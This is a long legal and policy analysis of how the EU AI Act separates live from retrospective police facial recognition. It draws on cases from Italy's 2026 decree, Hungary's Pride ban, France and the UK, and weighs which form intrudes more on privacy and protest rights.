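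By this standard, British Transport Police's ordinary deployments would probably be illegal in the EU, because most of the people on their watchlists have no known reason to be at that station on that day. In live searches, whom police look for can matter as much as how fast they search.

Police do not always need to know the target's name. If they learn that a terrorist group plans an attack at a particular time and place, they may search for its members without knowing who will carry it out. They must first have a database with the members' biometric data.

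Before a search, the police force must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes the system, the people it affects, the risks to their rights and the plans for human oversight. Then a judge or an independent administrative authority must decide whether the particular use is necessary and proportionate, and whether it covers no more time, territory and people than it needs to. A station can install cameras capable of live identification without this permission, but police need it each time they use the cameras for that purpose. The guidelines suggest that a prosecutor who supervises the investigation would not be independent enough to give permission.

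In an emergency, police may start the search before they have authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. According to the guidelines, this period generally starts when the cameras are on and the system makes its first comparison. If the authority refuses, police must stop immediately and delete all the data and results, including any reference database they built specifically for that search.

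### What police must do when they search recordings

Article 26(10) governs retrospective use (European Commission, *Article 26*). It lets police look for someone suspected or convicted of any criminal offence and has no list of serious crimes. Each use must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence.

For retrospective use, police must request authorisation either beforehand or "without undue delay and no later than 48 hours". Live use can begin without permission only in an emergency. Retrospective use has no such condition, so a force can routinely search first and request authorisation afterwards. The authority may be a court or an administrative body whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. The provision does not require the administrative body to be independent, as Article 5(3) does for live use.

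The largest difference is that police need no authorisation under Article 26(10) for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", as long as they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. In the station example, the detective has video of the theft and wants to know who the thief is. Running one frame against a police database is an initial identification, so the detective needs no authorisation. If police already know the thief's name and want to trace him through a week of recordings from other stations, that is a targeted search for a suspect and requires authorisation.

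The exemption is sensible because a picture of a crime already points to one person, and a judge may have little to add before police identify them. But identifying unknown people is an obvious use for retrospective facial recognition, so the exemption could cover a large share of searches. The authorisation duty may then apply mostly to the less common task of following someone through recordings. The duty also covers only searches for suspects and convicted people, so police do not need authorisation under this provision to search recordings for a missing person.

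Article 26(10) also forbids untargeted use that has no link to a criminal offence, a criminal proceeding, a present or foreseeable threat of an offence, or the search for a specific missing person. Without such a link, police could not take a month of video from outside a mosque and identify everyone who went in. If they were investigating one worshipper, they could point to a link with an offence, and the question would then be whether identifying all the others was strictly necessary.

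The preamble is firmer, stating that police should target retrospective searches by person, place and period and use a closed set of lawfully acquired video, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 95* page. The recital also warns against using the retrospective rules to get around the ban on live identification. A system that runs continuously but 40 minutes late has a significant delay under the guidelines' test, because most of the people it identifies will have left. But it keeps taking in new video and checks everybody in it, so the video is not a closed set and the search is not targeted. A court could use the recital to treat the system as an evasion of the ban or as unlawful retrospective use.

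| | Real-time use by police in public places | Retrospective use by police |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Specific victims and missing people; imminent threats to life or safety; terrorist threats; suspects and convicted people | Uses linked to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a specific missing person |
| Offences, when looking for a suspect | 16 listed types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
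| Authorisation | Before each use; in an emergency, police request it within 24 hours | Before use or, without any need for an emergency, by a request within 48 hours |
| First identification of a suspect | No exemption | No authorisation needed if objective facts link the person directly to the offence |
| Impact assessment | A condition of authorisation under Article 5(2) | Required by the general rules for public bodies that use high-risk systems |
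| Notification | Police notify two regulators of each use | Police record each use in the case file, show regulators on request and report annually |
| Deletion after a refusal | Immediately, covering all data, results and outputs | Covers the personal data linked to the use |
| Decisions based solely on the output | Forbidden if they have an adverse legal effect | Forbidden if they have an adverse legal effect |

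The two national regulators are the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. For live use, they report to the Commission every year under Article 5(6), and the Commission publishes its own annual report under Article 5(7). For retrospective use, police send annual reports to the same regulators, but Article 26(10) does not require anyone to publish them. The public is therefore likely to learn more about live use, even if police run far more retrospective searches.

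The rules for live and retrospective use are most alike on human checks. Both forbid decisions with an adverse legal effect, such as an arrest, that are based solely on the system's output. For both kinds of system, Article 14(5) also requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before police act on it, unless EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate for policing. The Act's preamble justifies the stricter treatment of live use partly by the limited opportunity for checks, but Article 14(5) sets the same two-person minimum for live and retrospective use.

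### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission distinguished real-time from retrospective use in its first proposal, in April 2021, and the definition of real-time use has barely changed since. The proposal would have banned real-time police use in public places, with three exceptions much like the present ones. The exception for suspects was wider than it is now, covering any of the 32 types of offence on the European Arrest Warrant list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The proposal classed retrospective systems as high-risk but did not require police to get authorisation for each search.

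In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a much stricter version. It would have banned live identification in public places by anyone, including private companies, with no exceptions. It would also have banned retrospective identification in recorded footage of public places, except by police who already had a judge's permission and strictly needed the search in connection with a specific serious crime that had already happened. Parliament therefore still distinguished between live and recorded footage, but would have put both bans in Article 5.

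In the compromise of December 2023, national governments largely kept the exceptions they wanted for live use. Parliament obtained a shorter list of crimes, a four-year sentence threshold and more safeguards. It lost its proposed ban on retrospective use, and the Act instead imposes duties on deployers. When Parliament announced the deal, it described retrospective identification as limited to people suspected or convicted of a serious crime, but the final text refers only to "a criminal offence".

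Moving retrospective use out of Article 5 also delayed the rules on it, because the Act's bans took effect well before the duties for high-risk systems.

### The dates, and the law until December 2027

The ban on live use has applied to both old and new systems since 2 February 2025. Penalties for breaking it have applied since 2 August 2025, but people could ask national courts to enforce the ban before then.

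The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 26(10), were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for biometric systems and the other sensitive uses in the same annex. The stated reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. This is a good reason to give manufacturers more time, but a weaker one for postponing the authorisation rule, since a judge can decide whether a search is necessary without a technical standard.

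Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply when they use a retrospective system that is on the market before December 2027 and whose design does not change significantly. This grace period applies to the system's type and model, so a police force could buy another copy of an existing product in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

The postponement also affects live use. The rule that two people must verify each identification is a high-risk duty, so it does not yet apply to the live searches that countries allow. Article 5(3) already forbids adverse decisions based solely on the output, but a careful check by one officer may be enough to satisfy it. Police must still carry out an impact assessment, because Article 5(2) makes it a condition of live use. The European Commission told them to do so even before the general rules on such assessments applied. It expected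 that interim period to end in August 2026, but it now lasts 16 months longer.

Until December 2027, the main EU law on retrospective police use is the Law Enforcement Directive (Directive 2016/680), which governs how police handle personal data. Article 10 allows police to process biometric data to identify someone only if this is strictly necessary and there are appropriate safeguards. EU or national law must normally authorise it too. The directive also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case from Bulgaria, the Court of Justice held that a country cannot have police systematically take biometric data from everyone accused of an intentional offence without requiring the police to show that this is strictly necessary.

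The guidelines contain an example close to the *Glukhin* case. Somebody organises a street protest without notifying the city, an offence with a maximum sentence of six months in prison. Police compare the organiser's face in recorded street video with photographs on social media. The AI Act does not prohibit this search, because it is retrospective. But the European Commission doubts in a footnote that the search would be strictly necessary under the directive, citing the *Glukhin* judgment.

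Article 10 of the directive does not distinguish between live and recorded searches, so the protester's main protection under EU law does not depend on the delay. But the directive has no equivalent of the 48-hour rule, and it does not generally require police to ask a judge before each search. Unless national law requires this, the police may decide for themselves that a search is strictly necessary, and a court might not review that decision unless someone later challenges it.

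## Uses that fall between live and retrospective

In June 2026, Italy's government proposed a law that would let police decide for themselves when to run a retrospective search. The draft would also have let them collect the biometric data of everyone at certain places or events, keep it for seven days and match it only after a crime. Police would collect the data live and match it later, so the scheme fits neither of the AI Act's categories neatly.

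### Italy's seven-day store of faces

Italian police had already tried something similar on stadium crowds. IrpiMedia, an investigative outlet, describes software that, if a crime occurred, could compare one person's face with the faces of all the spectators present. In March 2025 the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, told the Senate that the software met privacy requirements. Within about three months, the data protection authority had objected and the ministry had suspended the software. In 2021 the authority had also rejected SARI Real Time, a live police system, because it would have amounted to "indiscriminate mass surveillance", according to Biometric Update's *Real-time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*.

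Italy's parliament has extended the country's moratorium on facial recognition in public places to the end of 2027, the digital rights group Hermes Center (2026) reported. Under the moratorium, police can still use the technology if the data protection authority gives a favourable opinion.

The draft decree reached parliament on 24 June as the Camera dei Deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026). Article 8 required police to get a prosecutor's permission for live identification to prevent serious threats or to find missing people or victims of certain crimes. A new article of the code of criminal procedure, 359-ter, required a judge's permission for live searches for suspects. Article 10, which covered retrospective facial recognition, required no permission from anyone outside the police.

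Article 10 let police add facial recognition to existing CCTV and use it after any crime or attempted crime. The seven-day store was for places and events with public order needs. The business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore describes these as stadiums, large events and ticketed venues, often with allocated seats. The seats matter because matching a face to one at the turnstile could lead police to a ticket and then a name, even if they had no photograph of the person on file.

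The look-back period was therefore seven days. The capture-to-match delay could range from a few minutes to a week, and the match-to-action delay would depend on how urgently the officers needed to act.

### Are collection and recognition separate?

The Italian government argued that collecting data and recognising people are distinct stages, and that biometric processing would begin only after an offence (Magenta, 2026, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*). This argument has some merit, because if no offence occurs at a concert, nobody learns who went. Ordinary CCTV also stores pictures of everyone, and British Transport Police keep theirs for up to 31 days. If Italian police stored only video and made templates from it after a crime, the scheme would be an ordinary retrospective search with a fairly short look-back period.

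But the draft provided for storing biometric data, and under EU data protection law, collecting and storing data both count as processing. The timing of template creation also matters in practice, because software can compare one face with 50,000 stored templates very quickly, whereas police who have only video must first find and process the 50,000 faces in it. Police who store templates have therefore prepared everyone's face for a search before anyone is a suspect.

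The Italian scheme captured images immediately but compared them later, so the government had a decent argument that the AI Act's ban on live use did not apply. Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali, a coalition of ten Italian organisations including Amnesty International's Italian section, relied on a different ban. Its *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni nell'ambito del parere sull'A.G. n. 418* argues that the image store would openly violate the Act's prohibition on building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of CCTV footage. The argument is strongest for cameras in a public square and weaker for a dedicated camera at a turnstile, because "scraping" suggests taking pictures from a source that exists for some other purpose.

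At the end of July, a European Commission spokesperson publicly warned that the Act prohibits live identification in public places, with strictly limited exceptions, and said the Commission did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements there. The warning did not resolve the Italian dispute. Everyone involved accepted that live identification was generally illegal, but they disagreed about whether that prohibition, or any other, covered collecting faces for later use.

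### Who chooses the interval

Article 10 defined retrospective use as use after an interval long enough that it was not real-time under the AI Act. It did not say how long the interval had to be or give any other test, so the definition was circular. Paolucci (2026), a constitutional law researcher at Bocconi University, objected that this definition lets the user of the system choose which safeguards apply. The objection appears in *Osservazioni sullo schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, Paolucci's evidence to a parliamentary committee.

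Whether a search counts as live or retrospective matters most when police search while the crowd is still there, for example to find someone who has just stabbed another concertgoer. A live search requires a judge's permission and an offence on the AI Act's list, whereas a police officer alone can approve a retrospective one. The draft let the police decide which kind of search it was, and they have an obvious reason to call it retrospective.

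Paolucci asked for objective criteria in the decree or the ministerial rules that would implement it. Such criteria would not be hard to write. Italy could, for example, treat every search as live until the event is over and the crowd has gone.

Her central objection would remain even then. The AI Act exempts the initial identification of a suspect from outside authorisation when it is based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. The Italian draft kept the reference to objective facts but dropped both the direct link to the offence and the limit to initial identification, so an exception for the start of an investigation became the general rule.

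She also criticised the absence of any list of offences. Italian law allows wiretaps only for certain types of crime or those with sufficiently long sentences, and the draft applied a similar filter to live facial recognition but not to retrospective use. This omission undermines the government's assurance that matching would happen only after a crime. In a crowd of 60,000, somebody will probably steal a phone or light a flare, and either would be enough to allow access to the stored data.

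Part of Paolucci's case depended on a provision that does not yet apply. The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties to December 2027 took effect on 27 July, five days after she gave evidence. Padella (2026), in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*, called it a paradox that the EU had weakened its own Act just as it was criticising Italy. But Paolucci also relied on the Italian constitution and the *Glukhin* judgment, which the postponement does not affect.

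The coalition also found that the draft divided the paperwork oddly. Live use required an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, while retrospective use required only a data protection assessment, even though the seven-day store would affect far more people. But police had to consult the data protection authority before retrospective use, and only had to notify it after live use.

### Opinion 531 and the data that police may keep

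The data protection authority conditionally supported the draft in its Opinion 531 of 14 July. According to Magenta, the authority wanted the text to state explicitly that police could analyse the data only after a crime, and it found the definition of the places too broad.

If a prosecutor refuses permission for a live search, police must stop and delete everything except data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* reports that the authority feared this exception would substantially weaken existing safeguards. As another condition, it wanted legislation to define the cases in which police may keep data. The government did not list any.

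The exception shows how the two regimes could interact. Police with both powers at a stadium might lose permission for a live search but still argue that Article 10 entitled them to keep the same faces for a week. They could then search those faces after the next theft without asking the prosecutor again.

### What the cabinet changed, and what is now in force

The cabinet approved an amended decree on 4 August. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) reports that the changes limit how police may use and reprocess data from public places and give judicial authorities more control. Police may switch on facial recognition in existing CCTV only after a crime, and only to identify people already under suspicion. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) lists checks by both a prosecutor and a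 judge, deletion of images after seven days, and a ban on permanent biometric archives.

The reference to images could be important because the government's argument about separate stages becomes much stronger if police keep only images for seven days and make templates after a crime. A ban on permanent biometric archives achieves less, since it doesn't cover an archive kept for seven days. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, concluded that the basic scheme was unchanged but had more safeguards.

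It was also unclear at first which decisions prosecutors and judges would each make. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said only that both would have a role. For live searches under Article 8, the decision stayed with the prosecutor, who can authorise them for up to 15 days at a time and must define the area and the people sought. Il Post notes that in other parts of Italian criminal procedure an impartial judge gives this kind of permission. The Commission's guidelines also raise doubts about the impartiality of prosecutors who supervise the investigation.

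The government published the law on 15 September as Legislative Decree 160 of 2026, and it took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The final decree still has a special CCTV rule for places and events with particular needs. It also bans building biometric databases by mass, untargeted collection from the web. The AI Act's ban also covers CCTV footage, and it applies in Italy regardless of the decree.

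On 1 October, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that Italy was deploying live identification. Under the draft, the retrospective scheme still needed a decree from the interior minister setting out how the system would process biometric data and which database it would use for comparison. The interior ministry is also responsible for that data, so the coalition complained that the same authority would write the rules and apply them.

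Clearer drafting would settle much of the Italian dispute, including how long the interval must be and whether a judge is needed. It cannot make timing a sensible test for the seven-day store. A longer wait before matching would make the scheme more clearly retrospective, but police would have to keep everyone's face data for longer. The data protection authority's approach is better because it depends on whether a crime has happened, although it would be of little use without a list of serious crimes.

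### Other uses near the line

The same three intervals describe the other borderline uses. The times below are typical values, except for the one-month limit that French law generally sets on keeping public CCTV footage.

| Use | Capture-to-match delay | Match-to-action delay | Look-back period | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer photographs a person who is present | Seconds | Minutes | None | Outside the ban if it is an identity check |
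| Police search fresh footage during a manhunt | Minutes | Minutes | Minutes or hours | Disputed |
| Police identify people at a banned protest | Minutes to weeks | Days or weeks, for a fine | Length of the protest | Banned if real-time; otherwise high-risk |
| Software tracks people live without naming them | No identity match | Seconds or minutes | None | Often outside the rules on identification |
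| French police search criminal records with a picture from CCTV | Hours to weeks | Usually days | Up to a month | High-risk |

### When the officer takes the photograph

South Wales Police and Gwent Police introduced a facial recognition app for officers in December 2024. Under the forces' rules, an officer may use it on someone who refuses to give a name, seems to have given a false one, or cannot give one because they are unconscious or dead. The forces do not keep the photograph. In homes, schools, medical buildings and places of worship, officers may use the app only where there is a risk of significant harm.

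No British statute deals specifically with the app. People in England and Wales generally do not have to tell police who they are, with exceptions such as drivers and people suspected of antisocial behaviour. The app can therefore let police identify someone who was entitled to withhold their identity, which is a more serious objection to it than its speed.

This is live use by timing alone, because the match takes seconds and the person is still there. But the AI Act regulates *remote* identification, in which people typically take no active part. The Act's preamble also preserves identity checks in the person's presence. Under it, police should be able to use information systems, without authorisation under the Act, to identify someone who refuses or is unable to prove their identity, if EU or national law allows the check.

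A recital cannot create an exemption by itself, and a man who turns his head away from an officer's phone is hardly taking an active part. The Act could settle this case by expressly exempting a search of one face that an officer photographs openly at close range, while keeping the live rules for photographs taken from across the street or of a whole group. Legislators would still have to decide whether police may identify someone who has a right to stay silent, but that decision wouldn't depend on any of the three intervals.

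### Following a suspect a few minutes behind

Suppose a burglar runs from a house into a busy city centre. Police take video from the nearest street camera, find his face in it and move on to the next camera. Each clip is about five minutes old when they search it. Under the Commission's test, each search looks retrospective, because he has probably left that street by then. But together, the searches let police follow him through the city with a five-minute lag.

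The New Jersey court faced the same problem with Facebook messages that arrived every 15 minutes, and it refused to treat continuing surveillance as a series of searches of stored records. That reasoning fits the manhunt well, because the police want to know where the man is now and the age of each clip is only a technical obstacle.

The classification matters less for the most serious crimes. If the man were a murder suspect, a country that had adopted the Act's exceptions could allow a live search. A search for the burglar is legal only if it is retrospective, so its legality depends on a five-minute lag.

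Legislators could fix this by treating a series of searches as live if its purpose is to find someone's present location. Purpose is harder to prove than delay, but the search log would usually provide the evidence, because repeated searches for the same face in newer and newer footage are hard to explain any other way. The police would lose a useful method of catching burglars, but legislators already accepted that loss when they left burglary off the Act's list of crimes that can justify live searches.

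### Hungary's banned assemblies

In Hungary, the legality of using facial recognition at a protest depends mostly on whether the use counts as live or retrospective. In March 2025 parliament changed the law on assemblies to let police ban Budapest Pride, an annual LGBT march, on the ground of protecting children. People who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Parliament also extended police use of facial recognition to all petty offences, including this one.

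Under the Hungarian system, police send a picture to the state's forensic institute, which compares it with a national register of facial images from official documents. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and other rights groups argued that this could be real-time use under the AI Act, since police might get a result during the march. The government could reply that officers were sending still pictures after taking them, and that a fine would arrive much later.

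If the rights groups are right, the search is illegal, because attending a banned march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes. If police wait to search until everyone has gone home, the Act's ban no longer applies, and its rules for retrospective use do not apply until December 2027. Even then, it is uncertain whether a Hungarian petty offence would count as a criminal offence under those rules. In the meantime, marchers must rely mainly on the Law Enforcement Directive and human rights law.

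With a clearer definition of delay, Hungarian police would know how long to wait before a search, but marchers would gain almost no protection. Someone deciding whether to join a protest worries about being identified and fined, whether the search happens during the march or the next morning. The court in *Glukhin* addressed this concern better by asking whether a peaceful protester's minor offence could justify facial recognition at all.

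The march went ahead on 28 June 2025, and its organisers said well over 100,000 people took part. In July the police announced that they would not pursue the participants. The threat of identification evidently did not keep people away, although it might have done so at a smaller march in a smaller town, where each person is easier to pick out.

### Tracking people without naming them

France restricts real-time camera software by the kind of data it uses. The 2023 law for the Paris Olympics authorised a trial of algorithmic CCTV, which analyses live video and alerts an operator to predefined events. The government listed eight, including abandoned objects, crowd surges, fires and people who have fallen. The law forbade facial recognition, any processing of biometric data and any automated link to other files of personal data.

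Whether the software makes facial templates is a clearer boundary than "significant delay", because an inspector can check it by examining the software, without having to judge whether a delay was significant. This boundary also allows a quick response to a crowd surge, where a delay could be deadly and nobody needs to identify the people in the crowd.

Software can track a person without using their face. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 on Track, which finds people in video by features such as body size, hair, clothing and accessories. The chief executive of Veritone, the American company that makes Track, described it as a way to help police where the law bars them from tracking faces. Track worked on recorded video at the time, and Veritone was planning a live version.

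The AI Act is hard to apply to software that tracks people without naming them, because "real-time" and "post" both describe systems for biometric *identification*. The Commission's guidelines count some tracking of suspects as identification, but software that follows a red coat and a rucksack may never process biometric data or compare anyone with a database. A rule about how soon the software finds a name would not help, because the software could still follow the wearer from a clinic to a political meeting and then home, where an officer could stop them and ask their name.

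The Italian draft raised the same difficulty in its article on live use, which allowed identification "in a dynamic way, including localisation". The coalition asked whether this meant following someone from camera to camera. If so, it argued, the power was substantially more intrusive than a single identification and needed its own safeguards. That seems right, and the safeguards should also apply to tracking by clothing if it lasts long enough to reveal where someone has been all day.

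Some products can both track people and identify them. BriefCam, which French police have used to search recorded video, can filter people by appearance and recognize their faces. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, found in 2024 that police had used the facial recognition function at least once, and it ordered the interior ministry to make its use of such software comply with the law. A police force that owns such a product can cross the line French law draws between tracking and identifying people by changing a setting.

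### France's searches of criminal records

French police have a separate power to identify people by comparing pictures of their faces with photographs of suspects in TAJ, the national criminal records database. They do not need a judge's permission for each search. According to a 2022 French Senate report, the national police ran 498,871 such searches in 2021, and the gendarmerie, which polices mainly rural areas, ran about 117,000. The total, nearly 1,700 a day, is more than twice the number of retrospective searches in England and Wales in 2024, although France may count searches differently.

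France's highest administrative court upheld this use in April 2022, in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net. The court reasoned that the database covers millions of people and that officers could not compare so many pictures by hand. This shows that police need software to search the whole database, but it is a weaker reason for letting them do so for every kind of offence.

Footage from French cameras can also end up being searched under the looser rules for the database. The Olympics law forbade an automated link between the two, but an investigator looking into an offence can take a still from a camera's recording and run it against TAJ. Someone the live software was forbidden to recognise could be identified this way within hours. Better drafting could require a judge's permission for that search or limit it to serious offences. Moving the boundary between live and retrospective use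 would not help, because the search is retrospective on any sensible definition.

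## Whether live identification intrudes more than retrospective identification

Unlike a search of old footage, live identification lets police reach people while they are still on their way somewhere, such as a protest. This is a good reason for stricter rules on live use. Most of the other reasons apply to recordings too, and recordings bring dangers of their own because footage accumulates.

### The reasons in recital 32

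Recital 32 of the AI Act describes live identification by police in public places as "particularly intrusive". It says the practice may affect the private lives of much of the population and make people feel constantly watched, which could discourage them from exercising rights such as freedom of assembly. It adds that live use has an immediate impact and leaves police little opportunity to check or correct a result. The recital also warns of biased errors, but it attributes those to remote identification in general.

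Live facial recognition makes many people feel watched. In an Opinium poll of 2,000 British adults, 54% said it gave them a sense that "Big Brother" was constantly watching, and the same share agreed that people who have committed no crime should not worry about it. Face Int, a biometric security firm, commissioned the poll, which GB News reported in *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*.

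The feeling of being constantly watched depends less on how quickly police identify people after recording them than on how many places the cameras cover and how long police keep the results. Suppose police ran each day's video from every street camera through the same software overnight. They would learn as much about everyone's movements as they would from a live system, only a day later, and people who knew about it would have the same reason to feel watched. Live identification from a parked van is much less constant, since it covers one place and ends when the van leaves.

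The worry about immediate effects and hasty checks is about the delay between a match and police action. If the software mistakes a passer-by for a robber, an officer may be questioning them within a minute. A longer delay between capturing the image and matching it does remove this harm, because police can't stop someone who has already left.

Police may not use the extra time to check a match, though, and can still act on a wrong one. EDRi's *Retrospective facial recognition surveillance conceals human rights abuses in plain sight* (2023), an article by staff of Amnesty and EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, describes the case of a Frenchman called Mr H. After a burglary at a logistics company in 2019, police ran security footage against a database of 8 million faces, and the software listed 200 possible suspects. Police picked out Mr H and charged him, although they had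 no physical evidence against him. The court refused to let his lawyer see how the system had compiled the list and sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

Nobody in Mr H's case was in a hurry, but the defence still had no chance to examine the search that had led police to him. This account does not establish that he was innocent.

### How many people each search covers

A live system must scan everyone who passes to find the few people police want. The High Court (2026), in a judgment on the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition, recorded the concern that the overwhelming majority of those scanned are neither suspects nor people police are looking for. The court stressed that it was not ruling on the technology's merits. Zalnieriute's *Power and Protest* reports that South Wales Police scanned over 50,000 faces at mass gatherings between January and August 2019 and identified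 nine people for arrest, or about one for every 5,600 faces.

None of the three intervals determines how many people a search covers. Police who scan video of a crowd a day later process the same faces as they would have live. For this reason, *The Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition AI Tech in Policing* (2023), a briefing by the digital rights group CDT Europe, called the distinction between live and retrospective use arbitrary. CDT Europe warned that police could stockpile images of everyone in a place and identify them afterwards, which is close to what the Italian government proposed three years later. The group thought the important difference was between untargeted scans, which check every face in a video, and targeted searches, which try to identify one person.

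Calling the line between live and retrospective identification arbitrary is too strong, because a live scan of a crowd is always untargeted, whereas many retrospective searches start with one face from a crime scene and ignore the bystanders. Whether police scan live or later is therefore a reasonable proxy for how many passers-by they scan, as long as they only want a name. The proxy fails when they want to trace a known suspect's movements, because the software then has to check everyone in the footage.

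A retrospective search for a person's name also affects many people, because it compares one face with the millions in the Police National Database. A false match could implicate somebody who was nowhere near the crime. Queen Mary University of London's *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* reports campaigners' claim that police databases contain hundreds of thousands of innocent people. A live system compares passers-by only with its watchlist, and each risks a false match for the few seconds they are in front of the camera, while someone in the database risks one in every search until police delete the photograph.

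### Stopping people before they protest

Rest of World's *The changing face of protest* describes how police in Moscow stopped a woman named Zhivtsova on the day of an anti-war demonstration. The officers had a picture of her on their phones from a month earlier, when police had detained her for protesting against the war in Ukraine. Her hair, faded blue in the picture, was now teal, and the officers took a while to accept that she was the same person. They then held her for a few hours as a precaution, although she had not planned to attend the demonstration.

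The officers had checked the match, and it was correct. More time for checking would not have helped Zhivtsova, because the police were using the technology to keep a known protester off the streets, which required both a short capture-to-match delay and a short match-to-action delay. If they had identified her from video the next morning, they would have been too late to keep her away from the demonstration. A delay between capture and matching removes this harm, which is the best argument for treating live use more strictly.

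Police can use recordings of a protest to identify and punish people who took part, and the threat may keep others away from the next one, but they cannot use the recordings to prevent that same protest. This is the best answer to EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide for lawmakers that sees no salient difference in human rights terms between live and retrospective identification.

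Some police forces refrain from using live identification at protests. The Metropolitan Police did not use it at a large London rally on 13 September 2025, because they had no intelligence that individuals would threaten public safety. But the force made that decision itself, and protesters are better protected if the police need a judge's permission to use it.

Retrospective identification can still lead to serious intrusion. In the article on Mr H, EDRi and Amnesty staff also describe a Black Lives Matter organiser in New York whom police identified after a demonstration. They say officers harassed him at his apartment for four hours without a warrant, and that he had to fight a long legal battle to get false charges dropped.

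### What stored footage adds

Soon after the Commission proposed the Act, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, rejected the idea that delay makes identification safe. In the EDPB-EDPS *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), they asked why a significant delay should count as a mitigating factor when a mass identification system can identify thousands of people in a few hours. They expected retrospective identification of people at a political protest to have a significant chilling effect, meaning that people give up exercising a right for fear of the consequences.

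The two bodies called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places, by anyone and for any purpose, whether the video is live or recorded. They pointed out that a private security firm could threaten people's privacy just as much as the police. They also doubted that the exceptions for live use would stay narrow, since there would almost always be enough suspects at large to justify running the system continuously. The final Act partly addresses this last objection by requiring police to target specific individuals.

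Giannini and Tas suggested that retrospective use could affect people's rights more than live use, because it draws on a larger dataset and police have more time to process it. They made this argument in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog.

The size of the dataset depends on the look-back period. Suppose two cities both wait a day before matching any faces, but one deletes its video after two days and the other keeps it for a year. Only the second can reconstruct a year of somebody's movements on camera, but the AI Act's definition of retrospective use does not distinguish between the two cities.

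The Act's lawmakers saw the extra time in retrospective identification as a chance to correct mistakes, while Giannini and Tas saw it as a chance to find out more about people. An investigator could use the time for either purpose.

EDRi's guide to lawmakers says a long look-back period could reveal where someone went, what they did and whom they met over weeks, months or even years. It warns that journalists would find it harder to meet sources, and that people would feel less comfortable seeking healthcare or going to LGBT venues. In *Carpenter*, the U.S. Supreme Court had the same concern about stored phone locations. A live system could build a similar record only if police kept every identification. Limits on storage would therefore prevent more of this harm than a ban on live matching.

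Stored footage can also serve purposes that nobody had in mind when it was recorded. Police have to choose a watchlist before a live deployment, but a station that keeps video to investigate thefts doesn't have to decide in advance whom to look for. If the government later made abortion a crime, police could search old video from outside a clinic. If a student who attended a rally stood for parliament years later, a hostile government could search footage of the rally for her. The problem gets worse as the time between recording and matching grows, because more can change in the meantime.

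Daragh Murray, a law lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, called retrospective facial recognition "a step change in surveillance capability" in the subtitle of *Police Use of Retrospective Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), a *Modern Law Review* article. Officers could always watch old CCTV, but one officer would need about 40 years of full-time work to watch a month of video from 100 cameras (72,000 hours). Software makes such a search practical for ordinary cases.

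People are also less likely to know about a retrospective search. According to Computer Weekly, British police use live recognition openly, with cameras on a marked van, but can search existing images out of public view. Murray has warned that forces may be breaching their legal obligations by publishing too little about retrospective use.

Retrospective identification doesn't have to be secret. A law could require police to notify people after a search, as American law does after a wiretap, and police could also hide a live camera. But police can put up a sign next to their own camera, whereas the footage they search later may come from a stranger's phone or a doorbell, and nobody could have warned the people in it.

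Giannini and Tas also argue that people may stay away from a public event because they fear being identified months later. Making the police wait longer before a search would not reassure these people, as with Hungary's banned march, but a short limit on storage might.

EDRi still wants governments to restrict both live and retrospective identification. Its guide for campaigners, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), points out that EU countries may ban retrospective police use entirely, even though the Act does not. In January 2025, rights groups repeated their call for a full ban on retrospective identification by public and private bodies, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation*. The arguments about stored footage support strict limits on scanning crowds and keeping video, but they give much less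 support to a ban that would stop police from identifying one violent attacker by face.

### Which use keeps more people away?

There is little evidence on how much live or retrospective identification deters people from public life, and studies comparing the two directly are hard to find. Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance tech heightens chilling effects for disabled protestors* acknowledges that there may not yet be extensive evidence of how surveillance tools affect protesters in general.

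The most useful figures cover only live use. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) surveyed 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in January 2025. It drew a random sample from an existing panel, and 40% of those invited took part. It asked respondents whether knowing that police were using live facial recognition in a particular public area would affect their decision to enter it.

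| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| No effect | 67% |
| Would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there | 17% |
| Would avoid it completely | 4% |
| Would be more willing to enter | 8% |
| Unsure | 5% |

About a fifth of people said that live use might put them off entering an area to some degree, and people from ethnic minorities were more likely to say so. The question was hypothetical, so the answers may not predict what people do, and someone who would walk past a police van to go shopping might not walk past it to join a protest. The Home Office has not published a matching figure for retrospective use.

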